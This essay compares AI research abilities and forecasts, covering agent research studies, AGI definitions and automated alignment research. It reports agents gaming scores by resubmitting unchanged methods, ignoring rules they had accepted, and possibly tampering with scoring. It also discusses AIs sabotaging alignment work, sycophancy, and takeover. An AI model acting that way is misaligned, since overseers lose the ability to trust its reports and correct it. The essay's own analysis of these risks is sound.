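This is the kind of work one would expect to improve first, because a computer can check it. Anthropic says its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) also beat two researchers on an open problem in AI safety, but people chose the problem and decided how to score the answers.

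### A week of open-ended research

Agents performed much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as good evidence. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data in a table differ too much from the data a model learned from. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper on each question, with $3,000 for model use and additional credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers.

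The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software around the model, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

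The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, so the agents didn't fail for lack of hypotheses. They failed at deciding what to do with them:

- The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after 5.
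- The agent working on data tables rejected six approaches within 14 hours after small tests, and never tried a new approach in the more than 100 hours that remained.
- That agent then concluded that no method of the kind it was looking for could work, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.
- Both agents answered criticism mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed better experiments.

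These are failures at particular hurdles in Shockley's model, such as recognising a worthwhile result and making good use of criticism. The original authors had already thought of a good problem, but the agents still needed judgement throughout the project. This supports the earlier worry that a human partner can't always supply a missing ability in one separate step.

Neither agent abandoned the assumptions behind its earlier answers, though doing so was one of Yudkowsky's examples of a deep step in science. Both lost track of a longer project, as Ngo had imagined. Over the six days, they increasingly ignored rules they had acknowledged at the start, such as those on exploration time and paper length. They also finished with more than half of their money for using the model unspent, although they could check their budgets at any time.

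There are several reasons for caution. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approaches. Some of the main researchers are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement by AI is unlikely to come soon, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the study. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on data tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. That agent found a more realistic dataset, a clear improvement, but otherwise made most of the same mistakes. It also spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, much of it before settling on an idea to test properly.

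### How much help agents need at work

Company records cover far more tasks than two case studies, though outsiders can't check them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded, and reported that its researchers' agents succeeded more often between January and July 2026. But a human intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

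The figure probably overstates how independent the agents were, because it leaves out the tasks they failed. But an intervention could be anything from rescuing a hopeless project to mentioning a preference. OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant human steering, especially on more complex tasks.

OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced by type of work. High-level planning was a minimal share, even though the agents were doing more of every kind of work than in January. This is weak evidence that agents do little of the planning, because planning would be a small share of the text even if they did all of it. A decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while the code for the project might take thousands of lines. OpenAI gives more direct evidence when it says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

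### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has directly tested one kind of research judgement, using records of its researchers working with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In each of 129 records, it found a moment when the researcher went in an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

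Anthropic reports that its best model in November 2025 beat the researcher's choice in 51 per cent of cases, and its best model in April 2026 did so in 64 per cent. With 129 cases, chance alone could easily move each figure by 4 points, so the improvement was probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The test favours the models, because it uses only moments when the researcher chose badly. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. Suppose a fraction *w* of all the researcher's decisions are bad ones, and take the two percentages at face value. The model would then win a share of

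0.64*w* + 0.20(1 − *w*)

of the comparisons. This is more than half only when *w* is above about 68 per cent. A model like this could be very helpful to a researcher who is stuck, but it would probably make worse decisions than a good researcher over a whole project.

Judging others' work may be easier for AI systems than choosing what to do next. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that human experts noticed. For example, an AI reviewer and a human expert both objected that one agent had picked the personality traits in its experiments by hand. But the AI reviews mixed the most serious faults with many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. Both of the reviewed papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers recognise good research or would have rejected everything.

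This evidence fits the earlier profile of (10, 5) better than the theorem prover's (10, 1). The systems' judgement is weaker than their proofs but still useful: the agents had sensible first ideas, and Anthropic's model sometimes improved on a good researcher's decision. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured both abilities on the same scale.

### Whether the gaps are narrowing

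Judgement does seem to be improving. Besides the results on the test of next steps, Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Claude was also the judge here, and the mix of tasks changed over time. Many of these tasks have a clear goal, such as stopping a crash, even if the way to reach it is unclear. The agents writing papers, by contrast, had to decide when their evidence was good enough.

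The gap narrows only if judgement improves faster than proofs and engineering, and the available figures don't allow that comparison. On one test a speedup rose from 3 times to 52 times, and on another a preference rose from 51 to 64 per cent, but there is no natural way to equate points of preference with a doubling in speed. Astra is also almost at the maximum score on Tier 4, so if its scores for judgement keep rising, the gap will appear to narrow even if its mathematical ability is growing faster.

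Anthropic considers two possibilities for research taste. AI systems may fail at it for a time and then become good at it, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny. Or the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one may not come from more computing and data, in which case progress would require a new idea. Anthropic thinks a general stall in progress is unlikely, because none of the abilities it can measure has levelled off yet, but it says it is unclear whether today's methods can produce this judgement.

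Repeating the shadow evaluations would be a better way to find out, since the graders could apply the same standard to each new generation of models. Kirgis and colleagues tested neither Astra nor Anthropic's strongest models, so their results may already understate what the best systems can do. They plan to use more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic has deliberately limited Fable 5's ability to do advanced AI research, so a poor result from that model could reflect the restriction instead of a lack of judgement.

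## What an uneven profile would mean for predictions about AGI

Bensinger expects AI to far exceed human scientists as soon as the first STEM-level AGI exists, or very soon afterwards. He argues this partly on the grounds that the prediction is disjunctive, meaning that only one of several conditions has to hold. An AGI could overtake people by thinking faster, by being better at mathematics, by running on more hardware or by improving that hardware, and he thinks any one of these advantages would be enough. He calls the prediction that AGI will stay near the human level conjunctive, because the AGI would have to lack all of these advantages for long enough to let society adapt.

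Suppose an AGI has five possible advantages, and each independently has an even chance of being large enough to take it well beyond the human level. The chance that at least one is large enough is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97 per cent, so the chance that the AGI stays near the human level is about 3 per cent. Real advantages are unlikely to be independent, since a shortage of chips, for example, could limit several at once.

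The argument also depends on what a single advantage can achieve. One is enough to make an AGI far better than people at something, but to be far better at research as a whole, it may have to avoid being held up at any step. Rapid progress is then the outcome that needs many things to go right. If research has eight steps, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of becoming much faster, the chance that all eight do is 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent.

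### When one advantage is enough

Amdahl's law applies here too. If AI does 80 per cent of the work in a 100-day project 100 times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the project takes 0.8 + 20 = 20.8 days, which is 4.8 times faster. The table shows the speedup for the whole project.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
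| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI can speed up only 80 per cent of research work, making that part infinitely fast is barely better than making it 100 times faster. Extending the speedup to 95 per cent of the work would help far more. Forecasters therefore need to know which parts of research will stay slow, as well as how good AI will be at its best subject.

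Some advantages shorten the slow part itself. Suppose the 100 days consist of 20 days of thinking and coding and 80 days of running experiments. Thinking and coding 100 times faster would save less than 20 days. Better judgement about which experiments to run might make nine in ten of them unnecessary. The project would then take 28 days, even if the researcher thought no faster.

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, distinguishes coding from research taste, which covers setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. In the model, once AI has automated coding, further improvements in coding matter less and less because the company developing it runs short of computing power for experiments. Progress is usually fastest when the AIs' research taste improves quickly enough to make up for good ideas becoming harder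 to find.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) doesn't separate research taste from software engineering. METR, which measures how well AI systems do long tasks, therefore treats the model as a forecast of when AI research will be automated, not of how quickly AI will improve afterward. If superhuman taste made research orders of magnitude more efficient, progress could be faster than the model predicts.

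The slow share of the work isn't fixed either. Eli Lifland, an AI Futures forecaster, points out that a company with a vast supply of AI labour could move to research that needs fewer large experiments. A company testing a new drug has less choice, because it has to wait to see what happens to the patients.

Bensinger supports his prediction with the example of Go, where it took programs about a year to go from losing to the weakest professionals to being unbeatable by the strongest. But playing Go only involves choosing moves, so nothing else slows the program down. Proving a given theorem is similar, and AI's scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose almost as quickly, but chemistry and medicine are much less like Go.

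His definition of STEM-level AGI supports his argument here because it excludes systems with an ability so weak that it cancels their strengths, as could happen in Shockley's product model. One clear advantage would then make the system a better researcher than a person, though how much better would depend on how much of the work that advantage affects.

### Which ability sets the date

Suppose there are ten research abilities, and AI reaches the human level at one of them each year from 2026 to 2035. It then has half of them by 2030, nine by 2034 and all ten by 2035, and someone could reasonably call any of those three years the date of AGI. By 2035, it has also had nine years to improve further at the first ability, so there may never be a time when it is roughly at the human level in all ten. If AI reached the human level at all ten within a year, the choice among these definitions would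 change the date by at most a year.

Two current forecasts use very different definitions. The AI Futures Project forecasts the "automated coder", which exists once the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an expert panel's forecasts for AGI, which it defines much more broadly than the automated coder.

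| | Automated coder | The panel's AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Software engineering at the leading AI company | Every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Standard | More use to the company than all its human engineers | Better than the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of non-physical tasks |
| Cost limit | None in the short definition | Five times the cost of human labour |
| Assumption behind the date | Progress is as fast as technically feasible | Most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists |
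| Median forecast | Mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo) | 2050 |

Kokotajlo's date comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and his earlier median was late 2029. The panel's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert thinks is 80 per cent likely. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore half of that 80 per cent, or roughly 40 per cent. The experts' conditional figure of 75 per cent by 2065 similarly becomes 60 per cent, so the overall median falls between 2050 and 2065.

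An AI can have a serious weakness and still meet either definition. Suppose it does 90 per cent of a company's coding 100 times faster than the engineers, but takes five times as long as they do on the rest. Working alone, it would need 0.9/100 + 0.1 × 5, or about half, of the engineers' time, so the company would still prefer it. Under the panel's definition, an AI may fail at up to a tenth of the tasks in each occupation. If choosing problems is less than a tenth of a mathematician's tasks, a theorem prover that can't choose good problems could meet the standard for mathematics. But an AI that surpassed every scientist and was only an average insurance negotiator would not count as AGI.

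The definitions don't explain the whole gap of more than twenty years, because the forecasters also disagree about how fast AI is improving. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project give separate dates for separate milestones. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year, and a 60 per cent chance that it would follow within three. Compared with Lifland, a commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* expected the automated coder to arrive sooner, but AI that matches top experts at nearly everything to arrive later.

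In its second-quarter update for 2026, the AI Futures Project shows how one slow ability could change a forecast date. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes coding at AI companies about 2 times as fast, that the speedup minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speedup of about 20. The speedup minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the present speedup were only 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation would give 44 months.

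This extrapolation assumes that no part of the work stays slow. By the bottleneck formula, coding can become 20 times faster only if AI speeds up more than 95 per cent of it. The group's full model allows for a long tail of difficult coding tasks, and Brendan Halstead, another of its forecasters, thinks "epistemics and alignment" might become the bottleneck. An AI that writes code quickly still needs human supervision if it misjudges its own results or doesn't do what people asked.

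Halstead also cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggesting that Claude Opus 5 matches expert humans at research taste, at least on tasks with checkable answers. He takes this as a sign that human-level coding is nearer too. That inference depends on the assumption that the two abilities tend to improve together.

Other forecasts have similar problems. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the definition used on Metaculus, a forecasting website, is too strict because it includes robotics, which lags behind, and too weak because it doesn't require long projects or new scientific insights. An AI could therefore satisfy it without being much help to a scientist. When FutureSearch compared several researchers' forecasts, it had to choose a definition on which they roughly overlapped, which was that machines can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more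 cheaply than people. A system that can't do research could still meet that definition, because it only requires "most" cognitive work.

### Making AI more capable and making it safe

For forecasts of danger, the most important question about uneven abilities is whether AI will be better at making AI more capable than at making it safe. Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what people intend. If AI made capability research 17 times faster and alignment research 4.8 times faster, one year would contain what used to be 17 years of capability work but less than five years of alignment work.

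In a 2025 essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith recommends aiming first for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), meaning AIs that can safely do every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. This can't be harder than building a safe superintelligence, because a safe superintelligence would qualify. It is probably much easier, and the AIs could then help with the remaining work.

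His main worry, apart from AIs that deliberately sabotage the work, is that people may be unable to tell good alignment research from bad. Without good evaluation, an AI may learn to cheat on its tests or tell researchers what they want to hear. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people judge it:

- In "number go up" research, the aim is to improve a clear measurement, such as a model's error when it predicts text.
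- In normal science, researchers also have to judge whether an experiment was worth doing and what its results mean, but further experiments can test their interpretations.
- In conceptual research, such as philosophy or planning for AIs that don't exist yet, they can only think and argue.

Capability research benefits greatly from clear measurements but also needs taste and interpretation. Alignment research includes all three kinds. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about its experimental side, which he expects to be about as hard to evaluate as biology or physics. He worries more about the conceptual side, because people have a poor record of settling conceptual questions. Alignment researchers don't agree about which existing work is good.

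His proposed solution is to automate the experimental work first and do a huge amount of it. Automated researchers could test ways of evaluating harder work, such as dividing a judgement into smaller ones, or study what happens inside a network to see whether it can be trusted. He also says the conceptual work might turn out to be easier to automate, because nobody has to wait for an experiment. Companies have commercial reasons to solve the evaluation problem, since an AI that praises a company's bad plan for building AGI would hinder capability research too. The solution could still come too late if capability research accelerates sharply first.

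Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute are less optimistic even about experiments. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that alignment research contains more "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria for success. Because developers can't safely test a powerful AI by giving it the chance to do serious harm, they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply about the real system.

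Somebody also has to combine the results into an estimate of how safe the next system is. Suppose ten papers each provide evidence that it is safe, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 10 per cent chance of being false, the chance is at least one in ten. Copies of one AI are especially likely to share assumptions, because they share training data and weights.

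Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in research done by AI to be harder to find than human mistakes, partly because training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others. In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such errors. Physicists gave up the aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, after experiments and a better theory contradicted it. But if developers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI is safe, they may release it before anyone finds the error.

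Carlsmith accepts that judging a system's overall safety is partly conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that, for an alignment MVP, people could do most of this work without much help from AI. The disagreement is therefore largely about how far people can be trusted to judge a large amount of evidence produced by AI, and faster experiments produce more of it.

### Speeding up the abilities that safety needs

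If the abilities needed for alignment research are likely to arrive late, people could try to bring them forward. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, who work on AI safety, want AIs to be able to automate safety work earlier, relative to when they reach more dangerous milestones. People could then hand over the research to less capable, and so less dangerous, systems. Greenblatt and Stastny accept that some speedup of AI progress in general may be unavoidable.

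Wei Dai suggests improving AIs' strategic competence for a different reason. An AI that understood how poorly prepared people were might advise them to pause AI development and might help them do it. He adds that an AI with bad goals could use the same skill to take over.

The main objection is that capability research needs many of the same abilities as safety research. Poor judgement of evidence and difficulty with questions that have no answer key hold AIs back in both fields. The prompt "let's think step by step", which looked like a minor way to get better answers from a model, encouraged the development of models trained to reason at length. Any acceleration of capability research would also leave less time for work that AI may not speed up much, such as persuading governments to agree to a pause.

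The bottleneck formula shows how both sides could be right. Suppose AI does 95 per cent of capability research and 80 per cent of alignment research 100 times faster, and the rest of each is judgement. Now suppose someone makes that judgement 10 times faster.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup of capability research | 17 | 69 |
| Speedup of alignment research | 4.8 | 36 |
| Capability speedup ÷ alignment speedup | 3.5 | 1.9 |

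Alignment research gains more than capability research, and the gap between the two fields narrows. But capability research also becomes about four times faster, which is bad for anyone whose plan depends on having enough time.

A safer version would improve an ability that only alignment research needs, and philosophy is the usual suggestion. Whether this is possible depends on how far abilities share a common core. If Hanson is right that abilities have to be developed one by one, training in philosophy might have little effect on anything else. If Yudkowsky is right that there is a common core, a method that made AIs much better at philosophy would probably also improve their reasoning about messy capability questions.

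Some supporters reply that AI companies already spend so much on capabilities that a small safety project could add little. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the same project could easily improve safety research, unless the abilities really are separate. Another objection is that ability may not be the main obstacle. Current AIs can be sycophantic or dishonest, and even an AI with excellent judgement about alignment would be of limited use if people had no reason to trust what it said.

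### Agents that do alignment research

Anthropic has tested how well agents do alignment research that has a clear score. In the first study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to train a strong model using only the unreliable answers of a weaker one. This imitates the problem people would face supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

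Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. But when the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The team suspects it set up the transfer badly, and also notes that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models used to develop them.

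A larger study followed in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, invented facts and giving in to "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, in a repeated cycle:

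1. An agent reads earlier results and proposes a training method.
2. A monitoring AI checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test questions or copying answers from a stronger model.
3. The agent trains a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate program scores the model on three to five benchmarks, and the agents share the result.

Each benchmark is scored by the fraction of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the method closes. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, which penalises uneven improvement. A method that closes 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 per cent on a third scores 40 per cent (the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1), although the ordinary average is 57 per cent. The team also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

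The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures, closing 26 to 96 per cent of the gap. The leading methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not seen, and the ones chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They mostly did well in Petri, an automated audit in which another AI tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

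Twenty-eight human researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, Anthropic's summary compares the agents' best results, which closed 85 per cent of the gap on average over several runs, with the human proposals, which closed 20 per cent on average. The agents' best method for deception was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

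The contest was also unequal. Each person had up to eight hours to write down an idea and no chance to test and improve it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how good the chosen method is. If 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score would be about 13 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They see the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine them.

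Their test of human guidance was fairer, because agents did the work in both conditions. The agents started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30, and the results were similar. So the agents didn't seem to need a human to suggest a starting point for this kind of problem. The question isn't settled, though, because giving each agent a different direction helped a lot in the earlier study.

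The team also asked a weaker model to improve a stronger one. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 found training data that raised an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65 per cent in the Petri audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on that same audit, so this is weaker evidence than success on an unseen test.

The monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 was among the methods the team reported. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might interfere with the scoring.

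All of this is close to Carlsmith's "number go up" research, the kind he expected to be easiest to automate. It shows that some alignment work can be as suitable for AI as making code run faster. It is much weaker evidence about fuzzy tasks, such as deciding whether a new system is safe to release. The study was first called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and its later title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations, which leaves human researchers with the part that is hardest to check.

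Agents can't work in this way on a failure that nobody has learned to measure, perhaps because it is rare or appears only in more capable models. Some failures may also appear only after an AI has been working for days. With five agents and half an hour of training for each attempt, 150 attempts take 15 hours. If each attempt needed three days, the same 150 would take 90 days. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that alignment could keep improving, but more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

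## Why it is hard to reason about minds that do not exist

Forecasting which research abilities will arrive late requires reasoning about systems that nobody has built. People know only human minds well and can test only today's AIs, so where they lack evidence, they tend to assume that future systems will resemble one or the other.

### Imagining oneself as the machine

Most people answer the question of what an AGI would do with a year and a huge computer by imagining what they would do themselves. This is anthropomorphism, treating something that isn't human as if it were. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky says that this answer is generally wrong but is right about at least one mind, that of the person imagining it.

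An AI rewarded in training for every valid proof will get bored with trivial theorems only if something in its design or training makes it bored. Someone who hears of an AI that spends ten years proving trivial theorems might think, "I would get bored, or notice that the theorems were trivial," and wrongly conclude that no intelligent system could behave like this. Yudkowsky compares this mistake to believing in a ghost in the machine that reads through the program and hands it back if it disapproves.

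People make this mistake about abilities when they assume that those found together in humans will also be found together in machines. A teenager who wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school pupils, can almost certainly also plan a week's work and follow a conversation, so the examiners don't need to test for this. If a machine gets the same score, we need separate evidence that it has the other abilities. The correlations between benchmark scores described earlier are evidence of this kind, but only for abilities that benchmarks test.

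People often then fall back on definitions and refuse to count a strange system as a mind. Yudkowsky warns against this but comes close to doing it himself when he suggests, half in jest, that AIXI may not count as a mind because it couldn't recognise itself in a mirror.

A definition is harmless if people fix it before they see a counterexample. Bensinger's definition of "STEM-level AGI" excludes some lopsided systems, and anyone can check which ones. But if someone predicts that all AGIs will have good research taste, and then calls any system that lacks it "not a real AGI", the prediction can't be proven wrong. It also no longer helps a company that wants to know what its next system will be able to do.

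### Whether ignorance makes abilities look separate

Yudkowsky thinks that people who don't know what two abilities share will predictably overestimate how separable those abilities are. In his first conversation with Ngo, he said that even people who can't see the shared machinery should be able to work out which way they would change their minds if they saw it, and he complained that they rarely act on this.

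He was relying on the sound rule of probability that your present estimate should equal the average of the estimates you expect to have after learning more. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that proving theorems and choosing problems share most of their machinery, and that a full explanation of both would settle the question. You should then expect the explanation to move your estimate to 100 per cent or to 0 with equal probability. If you expected it to move your estimate to 100 per cent nine times out of ten, your estimate should already be 90 per cent.

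The rule doesn't include a reason to expect nine times out of ten. Yudkowsky's reason is that he understands the shared machinery, but he says he has had little luck explaining it. Without the explanation, his listeners have to decide how much to trust him, so his record of predictions matters.

We have some reason to expect the bias he describes, in which people who compare tasks tend to separate abilities too much. The differences between tasks are easy to see, because a proof looks nothing like a handaxe, but any shared machinery is hidden inside the brain. Ngo pointed out an equally good reason to expect the opposite bias, and Yudkowsky accepted it. Everyone we have met has had a whole set of human abilities, so we rarely see one without the others and tend to lump them together when we compare people.

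People have both overestimated and underestimated how closely different abilities are linked in machines. Strong human chess players can do many other things, but Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, could only play chess. Hanson, on the other hand, underestimated how many subjects a single system like GPT-3 could learn. We could make either mistake about proving theorems and choosing problems, because the same people do both but the tasks are very different. So if we don't know how an AI works, we don't know which way to adjust our estimate of how closely its abilities are linked.

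### Predicting a better reasoner

The novelist Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a human with artificially increased intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write this story. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses the anecdote to explain why people who are worse than a system at something can't predict exactly what it will do. If you could always predict Deep Blue's next move, you could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making that move yourself.

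We can still predict a lot about minds that do not exist. Deep Blue's programmers didn't know its moves in advance, but they knew it would play to win and would usually succeed. Similarly, we can be confident that a superhuman prover will prove a particular theorem even if we don't know any of the steps.

Arbital explains how this can be rational by imagining a second player, RandomBlue. On every turn, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you gave a 2 per cent chance, you have probably missed something and your position is worse than you believed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

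To interpret a strange move, then, you have to know which kind of player made it, and you may not know this about an AGI whose abilities are uneven. Suppose a system chooses a research problem that experts find dull, and you initially thought it equally likely to have no taste or excellent taste. A system with no taste might choose a dull-looking problem 80 per cent of the time. If excellent taste means taste as good as the experts', a system that has it might do so 10 per cent of the time, and the choice would raise the chance that the system has no taste from 50 to 89 per cent. If it means taste far better than theirs, the system might see value where they don't and choose such problems 40 per cent of the time, and the choice would raise that chance only to 67 per cent.

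Mathematicians may have to wait decades to find out whose judgment was right, while chess players find out within hours. So the better an AI's research taste might be, the harder it is for people to recognize it.

People could in principle predict Deep Blue's move exactly by doing its calculations with pencil and paper, but they would be running Deep Blue very slowly and would learn the move only when they finished. Very simple, closed problems are an exception, though research has few of them. In noughts and crosses, for example, people already know the best play, so nobody can surprise them by playing better.

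The limit also affects how developers can check a new design. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, anyone who approves the design of a smarter successor has to do so without knowing exactly what it will observe, think or do. A laboratory therefore has to judge how a superhuman researcher makes decisions, because it can't review all of those decisions in advance.

### Whether today's systems are evidence

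Studying existing AIs could replace some of this speculation, but Thane Ruthenis argued in 2023 that it helps much less than it seems to. In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, he pointed out that nobody would study the computer-controlled enemies in a shooting game from 2000 to learn how a language model works, although people call both of them AI. He argued that language models may be just as poor a guide to AGI, and that anyone who believes today's methods lead to AGI has to show it.

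His subject was safety, but the argument applies to research abilities too. If an AGI works differently from today's models, we can't infer much about it from their strength at proofs or their weakness at judging evidence.

Several commenters thought Ruthenis had gone too far. One argued that language models might fully automate human research while doing their complicated planning in written text, where people could read it. The commenter gave about a 15 per cent chance that AI would become able to automate research and development while still unable to do such planning within a single pass through the network, without writing it out. Ruthenis replied that it was incoherent for a system to be able to automate all research but unable to reason about consequences. This is a claim about which designs are possible. The commenter answered that the system as a whole would reason about consequences,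 but only in words.

The same commenter said that carefully designed experiments on current models could produce significant evidence about AGI, even if watching ordinary chatbots couldn't. Ruthenis conceded that his title might not have been the most accurate and that current systems do show something about how training works, but he mostly stood by his main point that we have little evidence that an AGI will share the limitations of today's models.

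The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the first AGI is to come from a process like today's. Call this probability *q*. Suppose that present systems suggest an 80 per cent chance of a lopsided AGI if the process stays the same, and that we would otherwise say 50 per cent. The overall chance is then

0.8*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*).

This is 77 per cent if *q* is 0.9, so present systems have changed the forecast a lot, but only 53 per cent if *q* is 0.1, in which case they have barely changed it. So "nearly no data" is right only if *q* is very small. Someone who expects AGI to come from larger versions of current systems can't easily believe *q* is that small.

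Ruthenis made a testable prediction that language models and similar AIs would not make stellar discoveries, such as inventing whole new fields on their own. OpenAI's release of more than 700 AI proofs in 2026 is some evidence against this, although proving a theorem is a much smaller achievement than founding a field. But leading systems now also get long training on checkable problems, and Ruthenis had allowed that a modified language model might not count as a "mere" language model. If one of these systems did invent a field, the same problem with definitions would arise, because people could disagree about whether his prediction had failed or didn't apply.

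### The record of past predictions

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills at perception and movement. This observation, now called Moravec's paradox, was the opposite of what many people had expected, because logic feels hard to us and seeing feels easy. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky explained that the skills hardest to reverse-engineer are the ones we use without being aware of them.

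The paradox is a good reason not to judge a task's difficulty by how hard it feels. It suggests that a machine might prove a new theorem before it can tidy a laboratory bench. But recent mathematics doesn't fit the paradox as it is often stated, as a rule that reasoning needs very little computing. A programmer can write down the few exact rules of checkers, but research mathematics has turned out to need enormous neural networks, and Astra's attempts at the Erdős problems were very expensive. The original pattern may therefore have mainly reflected which skills programmers could describe, and training has made that matter less.

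The debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson is a longer test of how well people can reason about minds that do not exist. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* examines what each said between 2008 and 2013 to judge whose followers would have been more surprised by later events. One of the questions was about Cyc, a project to build an AI by entering millions of facts by hand.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who was closer |
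|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which will come first, AI or simulated human brains? | AI | Simulated brains, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, so far |
| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, once designs become standard | Hanson |
| Will improving one AI project help the others? | Rarely | Often | Hanson |
| What matters most for progress? | Algorithms | Knowledge and computing power | Hanson |

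The review concludes that Hanson probably did a little better overall, though weighing the topics differently could make it a draw or a clear win for him.

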